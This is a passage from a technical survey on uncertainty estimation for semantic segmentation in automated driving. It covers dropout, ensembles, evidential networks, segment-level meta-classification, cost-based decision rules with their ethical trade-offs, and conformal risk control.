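| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Total entropy is 0.69 in both rows. In the first row, each model assigns a fairly high probability to a different class, which produces a mutual information of 0.37. In the second, both models split the probability between classes in the same way, so the mutual information is zero.

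Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. They reason that models trained on the same data should predict similar, spread-out probabilities for a blurred shape, but may predict different probabilities for something none of them has learned. A single ordinary network has only one set of probabilities per pixel, so its mutual information is always zero.

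### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. The network processes the same image several times, often ten, with different units switched off each time.
2. Each pass produces slightly different probabilities for every pixel.
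3. The mean of these probabilities gives the label, and their entropy, mutual information or variance gives the uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that running a network several times with dropout left on approximates Bayesian inference, which would average over all the networks that are plausible given the training data. The method works with any network that contains dropout layers and needs no retraining. But all the passes use variants of the same trained weights, which limits how much their predictions can differ. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), the resulting uncertainty estimates also tend to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of picking out the errors.

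A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its members can differ more than dropout passes do, but five members need five training runs, five sets of weights and five passes per image. A sub-ensemble saves most of this computation and memory by sharing the encoder, the large part of the network that extracts features, and giving each member its own small decoder.

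*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compares methods on the MUAD driving dataset. A full ensemble of four networks did better on most measures, though not on calibration, than dropout and several kinds of ensemble that require less computation. Averaging networks does not guarantee good calibration. Kirscher and colleagues averaged five networks on Cityscapes and still needed temperature scaling.

Ensembles can also fail on unfamiliar objects because their members learn from the same images. If all five networks label the mattress as road with 95% confidence, both entropy and mutual information are low.

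Test-time augmentation changes the image instead of the network. It flips or rescales the image, converts each prediction back to the original layout, and measures how much the predictions differ.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates uncertainty in a single pass. For each class $c$ it outputs an amount of evidence $e_c$, which is zero or positive. With $C$ classes, these values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

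$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}$$

Here $p_c$ is the expected probability of class $c$, $S$ is the Dirichlet strength and $u$ is the uncertainty. An example with three pixels and three classes shows the intended behaviour.

| Evidence | Strength | Probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |
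| (14, 13, 0) | 30 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

The second pixel has plenty of evidence split between two classes, as might happen with someone pushing a bicycle. The third has no evidence for any class, which is the ideal output for an unknown object such as a mattress. Softmax cannot represent the total amount of evidence because it depends only on the differences between logits.

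The usual training loss combines the squared error of the probabilities, their variance, and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Training uses only labelled examples of known classes, so the network's evidence is not guaranteed to fall to zero on an unknown object such as a mattress.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) argues that squared error also pushes predictions towards overconfidence. It replaces squared error as the main loss with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Here the distance reduces to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class $y$. The full loss also includes a term for overlap with the true segments, a penalty on overconfidence and a small squared-error term to stabilize training.

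On three sets of road images with unknown objects, the method had mixed results compared with the entropy of a softmax network. It raised average precision from 47.1% to 53.6% on LostAndFound and from 30.0% to 43.6% on RoadAnomaly21, but lowered it from 28.4% to 2.8% on RoadObstacle21. The weights of the loss terms were chosen using results on LostAndFound, so the gain there is probably overstated. Replacing squared error with the Wasserstein loss alone helped on all three sets, but the full method is not reliably better than entropy.

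*Identifying Out-of-Domain Objects with Dirichlet Deep Neural Networks*, by Hammam, Bonarens and colleagues, presents a different training method, which pushes correct predictions towards full certainty and incorrect ones towards equal probabilities. The system uses Dirichlet strength, with a threshold set by hand, to decide whether an object is known, and entropy to judge how reliable a known object's label is. With a small network, the method reached a mean IoU of 69.1% on Cityscapes, compared with 68.1% for the usual evidential loss and 65.2% for ordinary training.

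### Other single-pass estimates

Distillation trains a network to reproduce the uncertainty estimates of a dropout model or an ensemble in a single forward pass. The network also inherits their errors, so it will assign low uncertainty to an object that all the dropout samples or ensemble members misclassify in the same way.

Other methods measure how far a pixel's internal features lie from those of the training data. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) averages the features of each class over labelled images to get one prototype per class. The method gives each pixel the label of the most similar prototype, or marks the pixel as uncertain if that similarity is below a threshold.

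The training also uses unlabelled images from the new surroundings. The network labels two versions of each image, altered with different crops and colours. If a pixel's label differs between the versions, the label is probably wrong, and the network learns to mark that pixel as uncertain. Williams and colleagues tested this method on more than 700 labelled images from three settings, ranging from dense city streets to off-road tracks. In the hardest setting, it improved AUROC by up to 10.7% over other methods. In one example, the network segmented a horse on the road poorly but marked it as uncertain.

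Agreement between the two versions is only a proxy for accuracy. If the network labelled the horse as terrain in both, it would learn to assign high confidence to the wrong label. Like the calibration methods that adapt to new weather, this method needs images of the new conditions in advance.

### Cost and quality on the same network

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compared four methods using the encoder of SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation model. The methods were tested on Cityscapes images and on copies with heavy artificial rain or fog. A pixel counted as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image. The last three columns give the percentage of misclassified pixels that were uncertain. Since half of all pixels count as uncertain, random scores would give about 50%.

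| Method | Time (ms) | Mean IoU, clear (%) | ECE, clear (%) | Wrong pixels flagged, clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 59 | 76.6 | 0.95 | 76 | 81 | 80 |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 | 76.8 | 1.76 | 81 | 84 | 77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 656 | 76.1 | 1.30 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 decoders | 315 | 74.4 | 0.65 | 92 | 83 | 89 |
| Evidential | 73 | 70.8 | 4.97 | 51 | 75 | 67 |

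The sub-ensemble was clearly best on clear images and in fog, but it lowered mean IoU by two points and took five times as long to compute. Dropout took eleven times as long as plain entropy, yet the share of errors it flagged was only four points higher on clear images and was lower in rain. The times were measured on a data-centre GPU. A car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in 656 milliseconds.

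The evidential network was nearly as fast as the baseline, but on clear images its uncertainty estimates were little better than chance. It also lost almost six points of mean IoU, whereas Hammam and colleagues saw a gain, so the effect on accuracy depends heavily on the network and training.

Calibration did not improve consistently in bad weather. Test-time augmentation cut expected calibration error from 5.1% to 0.8% in rain but raised it from 3.1% to 7.5% in fog. The test is also lenient because it treats half of every image as unreliable, which a car cannot do. It ranks the methods but does not show how many errors they would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

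The relative compute times of ensembles and dropout depend on how many passes each method uses and how much of the network the ensemble members share. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, which deals with medical images, an ensemble of five full networks took about four times as long as dropout.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The entropy formula always splits total uncertainty into two parts, but these parts need not correspond to ambiguity and missing knowledge. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do. If the split works, expected entropy should be high where human annotators disagree but not on images unlike the training data, and the reverse should hold for mutual information.

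They used three kinds of data:

- Artificial 3D images of spheres and cubes had blurred borders, three simulated annotators, and test images with new colours, shapes and positions.
- Lung scans came with outlines by four different annotators, and the test scans included types of nodule missing from training.
- Street scenes from the video game GTA V served for training and Cityscapes as the unfamiliar data. To create ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues switched the labels of five classes, including road and person, to an alternative label with a probability of one third.

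Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty mostly worked on the artificial shapes. On real data, measures of epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar images, but measures of aleatoric uncertainty captured ambiguity only partly. On the lung scans, epistemic measures also often tracked disagreement between annotators. Kahl and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume the separation works, or that it helps with a given task, without testing it. Ensembles were the most robust method across tasks. Test-time augmentation was often an alternative that needed less computation, and it behaved like a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although two widely cited papers had used it for aleatoric uncertainty.

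In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) criticize the street-scene test because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce the switched labels perfectly. Real ambiguity, such as a dim shape that might be a post, is harder to model. They also object that Kahl and colleagues tested models of the two uncertainties separately instead of combining them.

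In their own experiments, Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations on three medical datasets with several annotators per image. In every model with an epistemic part, mutual information averaged less than 0.2 times the expected entropy, even on unfamiliar images, compared with 1.1 times in the two-model example above. They call this epistemic collapse, meaning that the models' predictions are so similar that total uncertainty almost equals aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the mutual information by a constant did not help.

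Collapse was less severe with ensembles than with dropout, and an ensemble of ordinary softmax networks did best overall. The experiments used small medical images, so the exact ratio may not apply to street scenes. But earlier work cited in the paper found that collapse gets worse as networks grow, which matters for the large pretrained encoders now common in segmentation.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also have no agreed definitions. Uncertainty about the mattress is epistemic if engineers can add a class for it, but Williams and colleagues argue that uncertainty about unknown classes is aleatoric for a network with a fixed list of classes, because no choice of weights could produce the right label. An engineer choosing a measure should therefore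 test it on the errors that matter, since its name does not reliably indicate what it detects.

### From pixels to segments

Uncertainty is high along the edges of nearly every object, including those the network has labelled correctly. Thresholding the uncertainty of each pixel therefore highlights many object outlines, from which the planner cannot determine whether there is really a pedestrian ahead.

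Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, introduced a method for judging whole segments, later called MetaSeg:

1. Divide the label map into segments, and each segment into its interior and its boundary. A pixel is in the interior if all eight of its neighbours belong to the same segment.
2. Average the pixel uncertainties over the whole segment, the interior and the boundary.
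3. Add the segment's size and shape. One shape measure divides the number of pixels by the number of boundary pixels. It is 5.3 for a 20 × 20 square and 1 for a strip two pixels wide. Wrong segments are often ragged, which makes it low.
4. Add the average probability of each class over the segment.
5. On images with human labels, measure how much each predicted segment overlaps objects of the same class.
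6. Fit a small model that predicts the overlap from the features in steps 2 to 4.

Meta classification uses logistic regression to predict whether a segment overlaps the ground truth at all, and meta regression uses linear regression to predict the segment's intersection over union (IoU) with the ground truth. Once fitted, both work without human labels and add little computation.

Besides entropy, MetaSeg uses a measure of how close the two highest class probabilities are, $D = 1 - p_{\text{first}} + p_{\text{second}}$. For a pixel split evenly between person and rider, $D$ reaches its maximum of 1, but entropy reaches only 24% of its maximum because the other 17 classes are ruled out. That may explain why a segment's IoU correlated more strongly with its average $D$ (−0.85) than with its average entropy (−0.70).

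Rottmann and colleagues also adjusted the IoU. If a pole in front of a car splits the predicted car into two correct halves, the ordinary IoU of each half is only about 50%. The adjusted IoU excludes the parts of the true object that other predicted segments of the same class cover, so both halves score close to 100%.

They tested MetaSeg on the 500 Cityscapes validation images with a strong network (Xception65) and a weaker one for mobile devices (MobilenetV2). $R^2$ is the share of the variation in IoU that the predictions explain. All numbers are percentages.

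| Measure | Xception65, all features | Xception65, entropy only | MobilenetV2, all features | MobilenetV2, entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for "no overlap" | 87.7 | 77.9 | 86.8 | 76.7 |
| $R^2$ for IoU | 75 | 49 | 81 | 49 |

In results from 2018, Xception65 produced 45,194 segments, of which 11,331 had no overlap with their class in the ground truth. MetaSeg flagged 6,851 of these false segments and missed 4,480. Its accuracy of 82% implies that it also rejected about 3,700 real segments. That is roughly 14 correct alarms, 9 misses and 7 false alarms per image. Accepting every segment would have been 75% accurate. Engineers can catch more false segments by lowering the threshold for rejecting a segment, but they will then reject more real ones.

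The counts leave out segments with no interior (those without a 3 × 3 block of pixels), such as a distant pedestrian two pixels wide. In a later experiment on video, 19% of all predicted segments had no interior.

### Adding video

A false segment often appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2019) uses this by tracking segments through a video. The method shifts each segment by its recent movement and matches it to a segment of the same class that it overlaps in the next frame. If a segment disappears briefly, the method predicts where it should reappear from a straight line through its earlier positions. The small model then receives features from the current frame and up to ten previous ones.

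AUROC rose by 5.0 percentage points and $R^2$ by 5.6 compared with a linear model using single frames. Only part of this gain came from using video, because Maag and colleagues also tried stronger models. On KITTI, which contains street videos from Karlsruhe, gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) reached an AUROC of 88.7% using six frames. The linear model reached 85.1% with a single frame and did not improve with earlier frames. On VIPER, which contains video-game scenes, all the models did best with several frames.

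Small segments benefit less from tracking because they have shorter histories. On VIPER, segments lasted 4.4 frames on average, while those with at least 1,000 interior pixels lasted 19.9.

KITTI had only 142 labelled images, so Maag and colleagues also tried using a stronger network's predictions as training labels. For predicting IoU, this worked almost as well as human labels, with an $R^2$ of 86.9% compared with 87.0%. A manufacturer could therefore train an IoU predictor without labelling many images, though any mistakes the two networks share would count as correct during training.

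### MetaSeg in bad weather

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested an adapted MetaSeg on three networks. They fitted it on 300 Cityscapes images, then tested it on another 200 and on ACDC images taken in adverse conditions. They compared it with their own predictor, a similar logistic model that uses size, shape, class probabilities and the predicted class. The table gives AUROC in percent. The results for adverse conditions come from a set of 400 images.

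| Network | MetaSeg, clear | MetaSeg, adverse | Other predictor, clear | Other predictor, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 73.6 | 69.7 | 81.2 | 74.0 |
| DeepLab | 84.2 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 74.4 |
| OCRNet | 83.8 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 78.8 |

On clear images, MetaSeg's results for DeepLab and OCRNet are close to those of 2018. In adverse conditions, all results fall, and the other predictor does better than MetaSeg for every network. As with temperature scaling, fitting only on clear-day images is not enough.

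Kang and colleagues also tested discarding the 10% of segments in each image that look most suspicious. With MetaSeg, between 49% and 57% of the remaining segments in the adverse images still had no overlap with their class. Many of these are probably small fragments, since the count gives a ten-pixel patch the same weight as a bus, but the result shows that discarding a fixed 10% achieves little in bad weather. MetaSeg did not leave demonstrably fewer false segments than the other predictor in any of the comparisons.

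MetaSeg beat an entropy-based ranking, but that ranking used the entropy of the predicted failure probability, not pixel entropy. A segment with a 95% chance of being false has low entropy by this measure, so the ranking tends to keep the segments that a system should discard.

A higher AUROC did not always mean better decisions either. For DeepLab on clear images, MetaSeg had the higher AUROC but left slightly more false segments, 24.7% against 24.5%. AUROC covers all thresholds and pools the segments of all images, while a car has to decide on each image at one threshold.

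*MetaErr* (2026) trains a separate network to predict the IoU of a segmentation directly from the image, without hand-made features. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) builds on an earlier method, MetaDetect, and applies meta classification to boxes around people instead of to segments.

### Objects without a segment

MetaSeg can only check segments that the network has predicted. If the network labels a shadow as a person, MetaSeg can examine that "person" segment and reject it. But if the network labels a child as road, the child's pixels become part of the road segment, and there is no "person" segment to check.

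The road segment itself contains almost no sign of the child. Suppose it covers 700,000 pixels, of which 400 belong to the child. The road label is still right for more than 99.9% of the segment, so MetaSeg should rate it as excellent. Even if the uncertainty at each of the child's pixels rose from zero to its maximum of 1, the segment's average would rise by only 0.0006. The pixel map might show a bright spot at the child, but averaging over the segment makes it almost undetectable.

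Similarly, a mattress labelled as road becomes part of an otherwise correct road segment, whereas one labelled as a car forms a false car segment that MetaSeg can reject. The AUROC values above do not reflect objects absorbed into correct segments, because they are calculated only over predicted segments. Kang and colleagues explicitly exclude missed objects that have no segment.

One way around this is to generate extra candidates and use meta classification to discard the bad ones. *MetaFusion* (2019) generates them with a second decision rule that favours rare classes. *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) uses estimated distance to separate foreground objects from the background. For person detectors, the 2026 paper applies its classifier before the detector removes overlapping boxes, so it can keep a person's box that would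 otherwise be lost. All three methods can recover an overlooked person only if an earlier step proposes a candidate at that location.

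## Turning probabilities into decisions when errors have unequal costs

A decision rule turns a pixel's class probabilities into a label. With correct probabilities, argmax makes the fewest mistakes on average, but it counts a missed person the same as a false alarm. Other rules weight mistakes by how serious they are or limit the share of person pixels that the network misses.

### The expected-cost rule

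Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, describe such rules with a cost matrix. Its entry $c(j,k)$ is the cost of predicting class $j$ when the true class is $k$, and correct predictions cost nothing. The rule picks the class with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_j \sum_k c(j,k)\, p_k$$

If every mistake has the same cost $\lambda$, predicting class $j$ has an expected cost of $\lambda(1-p_j)$. This is lowest for the most probable class, so minimizing expected cost reduces to argmax. Only the ratios between costs affect the decision, so multiplying the whole cost matrix by ten changes no label.

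Suppose a calibrated network gives a pixel a probability of 0.90 for road and 0.10 for person. Missing a person has a cost of 20, and a false alarm has a cost of 1. The last column shows the same pixel in an overconfident network that outputs 0.98 for road and 0.02 for person.

| Label | Expected cost, person at 0.10 | Expected cost, person at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 |
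| Person | 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |

With calibrated probabilities, the rule chooses "person" even though road is nine times as likely. It does so whenever $p$, the probability of a person, satisfies $20p > 1 - p$, or $p > 1/21$ (about 4.8%). The overconfident network's probability for "person" is below this threshold, so the rule chooses "road" even though one in ten such pixels shows a person. At this pixel, the overconfidence has the same effect as reducing the cost of a missed person from 20 to 3.7.

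Argmax chooses "road" in both cases, so mean IoU would not reveal the problem. Temperature scaling never changes the argmax label, but it can change the label chosen by the cost-based rule, because a temperature of about 1.8 raises 0.02 back to 0.10. A low ECE is not enough for this rule, because ECE measures calibration only for the most probable class.

### Class frequencies as costs

A full matrix for 19 classes contains 342 costs. A simpler version makes the cost depend only on the true class. If missing class $k$ costs $w_k$, the expected cost of predicting $j$ is the sum of $w_k p_k$ over all classes except $j$. This sum is lowest for the class with the largest $w_j p_j$.

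The maximum likelihood rule sets $w_k = 1/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of training images in which class $k$ covers that pixel position:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{p_k}{\pi_k}$$

The maximum likelihood rule takes its name from the likelihood $P(x \mid k)$ in Bayes' theorem, $p_k = P(x \mid k)\,\pi_k / P(x)$, where $x$ is the image. Dividing $p_k$ by $\pi_k$ leaves this likelihood times $1/P(x)$, which is the same for every class. The rule therefore picks the class for which the image is most typical, however rare that class is, whereas argmax picks the class that is most probable given the image.

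If each class's probability is divided by the class's frequency before the highest score is chosen, rarer classes need less probability to be selected. In *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) used a Volkswagen dataset with about 115 times as many pixels of drivable surface as of people. With these overall frequencies, a pixel that could only be one of these two classes is labeled "person" once the probability of a person exceeds 1/116, or less than 1%. The rule finds people to whom the network gave little probability, but it also labels many shadows and posts as people. Where "person" is the rarest class, every pixel that argmax labels "person" keeps that label, so the rule can only add person pixels.

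Chan and colleagues counted frequencies separately at each position because their network could learn where pedestrians rarely appear. Their training images showed none in the upper part of the picture, and each network output depended on up to two thirds of the image, enough to infer roughly where a pixel lies. The network could therefore assign pedestrians too low a probability there and miss someone on a rising street. Dividing by the low local frequency counteracts this bias, but it also produces scattered errors, such as patches of pavement high up in the image, because even a tiny probability becomes large when divided by a tinier frequency. To limit these errors, they smoothed the frequencies and set a minimum of 0.00001.

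They trained a network on 19,800 images, which included highways and country roads, and tested it on 200. Precision and recall in the table are averages over person segments.

| Measure | Argmax | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Person recall | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Person precision | 61.1% | 37.4% |
| People missed completely | 36% | 17% |
| Predicted person segments (true number: 368) | 289 | 857 |
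| Mean IoU, all classes | 68.8% | 63.6% |

The rule halved the share of people the network missed completely, but it also predicted more than twice as many person segments as there were. *MetaFusion* measured the same trade-off on the 500 Cityscapes validation images and then filtered the extra segments with a version of MetaSeg. It also tested a weaker adjustment that limits the cost ratio between any two classes to ten. The table counts segments of people, including riders, for MobileNetV2 and the stronger Xception65.

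| Rule | MobileNetV2, missed | MobileNetV2, false | Xception65, missed | Xception65, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 839 | 865 | 679 | 774 |
| Weaker adjustment | 631 | 1,644 | 530 | 1,314 |
| Maximum likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 421 | 3,003 |
| Maximum likelihood, filtered | 553 | 1,606 | 508 | 1,272 |

For MobileNetV2, the unfiltered rule adds 11 false segments for each person it recovers, and filtering reduces this to 2.6. The weaker adjustment is a fairer comparison because it produces about as many false segments as the filtered rule. Filtering recovers 78 more people than the weaker adjustment with MobileNetV2, but only 22 more with Xception65. *MetaFusion* attributes the smaller benefit mainly to the stronger network's higher confidence, which leaves fewer places where the two rules give different results.

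Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. Walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians in Cityscapes, so the rule could favour a fence over a person. *MetaFusion* avoids this by merging the 19 classes into eight categories. The implied penalties also depend on where engineers collected their images. Cityscapes has about 25 times as many road pixels as person pixels, compared with 115 times as many in the Volkswagen data. The penalty for missing a person is therefore several times higher with the Volkswagen data, only because it contains more roads without pedestrians.

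### Three cost matrices on one network

Chan and colleagues applied three cost matrices to the same DeepLabv3+ network, which reached a mean IoU of 79.6% on the Cityscapes validation images with argmax. To reduce the number of costs to set, they sorted the classes into six groups and gave confusions within a group a cost of only 0.1. Overlooking the sky endangers nobody, so except in the equal-cost case they set the cost of predicting "sky" so high that the network almost never predicted it.

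- The "robotistic" matrix gives every mistake the same cost and is equivalent to argmax.
- The "altruistic" matrix protects all road users, especially pedestrians. Its costs range from 1 to 1,000.
- The "egoistic" matrix has the same range of costs but considers only the safety and comfort of the car's passenger.

Chan and colleagues chose the numbers ad hoc and do not present them as accurate models of these attitudes. They measured pixel precision and recall in regions where road or sidewalk is usually the most common class.

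| Class and region | Measure | Robotistic | Altruistic | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, street | Precision | 89.9% | 41.1% | 93.9% |
| Person, street | Recall | 95.0% | 99.8% | 70.1% |
| Person, sidewalk | Precision | 88.4% | 39.4% | 95.1% |
| Person, sidewalk | Recall | 93.9% | 99.9% | 54.8% |
| Building, street | Precision | 81.0% | 22.6% | 15.2% |
| Building, street | Recall | 94.9% | 93.7% | 99.9% |

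For every 1,000 true person pixels in the street region, the robotistic matrix misses 50 and adds about 107 false ones. The altruistic matrix misses 2 and adds about 1,430, so each additional person pixel it finds comes with about 27 more false ones. The egoistic matrix misses 299 and adds about 46.

Chan and colleagues report that the network mainly overlooked small visible parts of people standing behind cars or around corners, so the 50 pixels missed by argmax are not a random sample. One of these people could be a child about to step into the road, so a few percentage points of pixel recall can matter more than their size suggests. With the altruistic matrix, the network completely missed hardly any person segments, but it predicted many false ones.

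As a side effect, the altruistic cost matrix lowered building precision from 81.0% to 22.6% without increasing recall. An engineer who raises the cost of missing one class should therefore check the predictions for all the other classes.

### Who sets the costs

Chan and colleagues argue that engineers who leave the costs of errors unstated are still choosing them. A segmentation network outputs probabilities, so some rule has to turn them into labels. Different rules miss different numbers of people, so over many journeys, choosing a rule means weighing human lives against other considerations. An engineer who keeps argmax assigns the same cost to mistaking a person for road as to mistaking road for a person, perhaps without noticing. The argument applies to any system that acts on a single label per pixel, but it does not establish what the costs should be.

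Germany's ethics commission on automated driving requires that protecting individuals take precedence over all utilitarian considerations. A strict reading would forbid the network from ever mistaking a human for something else. Under the expected-cost rule, this means assigning an infinite cost to missing a person, which lowers the probability threshold for predicting "person" to zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the network would label every pixel "person" and the car could not drive. Even someone who rejects trade-offs in principle would therefore have to accept a small risk of missing people.

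A consequentialist would choose the cost of each error by comparing outcomes, but the table above gives outcomes in pixels, and we don't know how many injuries those correspond to. Opinion polls are another way to set the costs, but Chan and colleagues point out that moral intuitions about such dilemmas vary strongly between cultures.

Rottmann and colleagues present the maximum likelihood rule as a way to avoid choosing explicit numbers, but the rule still sets costs based on how often each class appears in the training images. *MetaFusion* says that methods that learn the costs during training remove the ethical problem of fixing them in advance. An engineer must still choose the training objective, so the value judgement remains. Chan (2022), in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*, again aims to make the choice of costs transparent, without recommending a cost matrix.

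Another objection is that costs should be applied in planning, because the harm from missing a person depends on the car's speed and path. A fixed cost matrix assigns the same cost to missing a person on the pavement 60 metres away as to missing one in the lane ten metres away. A planner that received the probabilities could compare the expected costs of braking and driving on. A label map made with unequal costs discards those probabilities, so a pixel with a 5% chance of being a person and one with a 95% chance can both be labelled "person". If the planner is also cautious around people, the system counts the same risk twice.

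This objection is persuasive for systems that pass probabilities on. Many planning modules need a list of objects, though, so perception has to apply a threshold, and the planner cannot brake for a person whom perception has discarded. Chan and colleagues leave open how cost-based labels affect sensor fusion and trajectory planning. Their work on class frequencies suggests a compromise in which the system computes the maximum likelihood map alongside the argmax map, with almost no extra computation, and uses disagreements between them as a sign that it may have overlooked someone.

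### Costs during training

The rules so far change only how the system uses a trained network. In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018) also account for the severity of errors during training. They argue that a network with limited capacity may approximate the probabilities well on average but poorly where mistakes are serious.

Their method uses utilities, which are high for good outcomes, instead of costs. It alternates between choosing the label with the highest expected utility for each training pixel and adjusting the network's weights. The training loss for a pixel is

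$$-\ln p_y \;-\; \ln \sum_k u(h,k)\, p_k$$

plus the usual penalty on large weights. Here $y$ is the true class, $h$ the chosen label and $u(h,k)$ the utility of choosing $h$ when the truth is $k$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second rewards the network for making the chosen label useful.

Cobb and colleagues tested this on CamVid with a small network and assigned high utility to finding pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They compared it with standard training and with the common alternative of multiplying the cross-entropy of important classes by a weight. All three networks chose labels by expected utility at test time.

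| Training | Pedestrian IoU | Car IoU | Road IoU | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.676 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.685 |

Pedestrian IoU doubled but remained very low, so the experiment provides little evidence about modern networks. Most of the gain in utility came from the decision rule. The standard network had a utility of 0.619 with argmax. Choosing labels by expected utility raised this to 0.676, and loss-calibrated training added only another 0.009.

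Weighting the classes can also reduce accuracy when many training labels are wrong. In a test on handwritten digits, Cobb and colleagues replaced half the training labels with random ones. The weighted network then did worse than the standard one because it overfitted the wrong labels of the important classes.

Costs built into training are also hard to change later. A manufacturer that wanted different costs near a school and on a motorway would need several networks, whereas with a decision rule applied after training, it would only need to change the costs in the rule. Chan and colleagues warn that cost-based training biases the softmax probabilities.

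### Setting a limit on missed pixels

A regulator may find it easier to limit the share of people a system misses than to put a number on how bad each miss is. Medicine has similar limits. Cobb and colleagues mention that Britain's National Health Service sets thresholds for the sensitivity and specificity of diagnoses. Conformal prediction and conformal risk control are statistical methods for meeting such limits.

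Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Fu and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*, summarize the standard procedure, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate:

1. Collect $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability of its true class. A high score means that the network did poorly.
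3. Sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the limit.
4. For a new example, keep every label whose score does not exceed the limit.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the limit is the 90th lowest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it falls within the limit at least 90% of the time. With a limit of 0.92, the pixel from the first example would receive the set {road, person}, since the two labels have scores of 0.10 and 0.90.

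Conformal prediction applied to each pixel separately produces sets of possible labels that are hard to use. Viti, Karabelas and Holler (2025) point out in *CONSIGN* that these sets ignore how neighbouring pixels belong together, so they allow meaningless combinations, such as an animal labelled as a random patchwork of half sheep and half cow. Their method runs a network several times, finds the main ways in which whole regions change together, and permits only those changes.

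Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits an average error over whole images. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, describe it for an object class against a background. Applied to people in street scenes, it would work as follows:

1. Collect $n$ labelled images with people in them that the network did not train on.
2. For a threshold $\tau$, mark every pixel whose probability of "person" is at least $\tau$.
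3. Compute the share of true person pixels left unmarked in each image, and average these shares. Call the result $\hat{R}(\tau)$.
4. Repeat this for other thresholds, and choose the highest one that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

5. Use this threshold on new images.

The term $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case, in which the system misses every person pixel in the new image. With 100 images and a limit of 10%, the average on the calibration images may be at most 9.1%. Suppose the network misses 14% of person pixels at a threshold of 0.5, 9.6% at 0.2 and 8.8% at 0.1. Of these thresholds, only 0.1 is acceptable, because 9.6% is below the 10% limit but above 9.1%. The expected share of missed person pixels in a new image is then at most 10%.

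Stricter limits need more images. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) gives the minimum for a limit of $\alpha$ as $1/\alpha - 1$, which is 99 images for a limit of 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

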